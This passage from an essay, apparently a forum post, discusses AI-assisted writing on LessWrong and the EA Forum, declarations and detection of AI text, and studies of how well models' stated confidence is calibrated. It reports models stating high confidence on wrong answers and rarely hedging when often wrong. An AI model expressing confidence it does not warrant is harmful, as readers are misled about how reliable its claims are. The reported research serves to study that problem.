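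Neel Nanda, who often dictates a draft and has AI tidy it up, asked whether authors could instead declare that they stood by a post as much as if they had written every word. A moderator replied that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and that many new users put such declarations above substantially AI-written slop. The moderators said that even some high-karma users get it wrong. In the comments on *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, one user defended a long series of posts that AI had produced from dictation, then reread them, found them "basically useless" and rewrote almost every sentence by hand.

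The EA Forum has come close to testing declarations that take little effort to make. It first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of their posts. Some who had used AI only for research added needless disclosures, while some low-effort AI posts opened with a claim that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text. In July 2026 the forum dropped the requirement and began labelling posts automatically with detection software. The moderators' account fits the prediction that careless authors will copy a statement that takes no effort to make, but it gives no counts, and detectors make mistakes.

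Detection solves only part of the problem. An author can ask a model for a plausible crux or credence and reword it, and no detector can show whether the author believes it.

### Whether models' stated confidence is calibrated

If an author lets a model choose the number, the number's value to readers depends partly on the model's calibration. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. A model with an error that large might say 90% and be right less than half the time. The match between how confident the wording was and whether the answer was correct ranged from perfect to reversed, with more confident wording on wrong answers. The subject and the preceding conversation also strongly affected how the models expressed uncertainty.

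Ulmer and colleagues also describe a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Developers have since replaced these models with much more capable ones, so the figures may not apply to the models that authors use now.

A model's 70% estimate would be more useful as a forecast if the model were better calibrated, but it still wouldn't show what the author believes. An author could report the figure as the model's estimate and give their own beside it.
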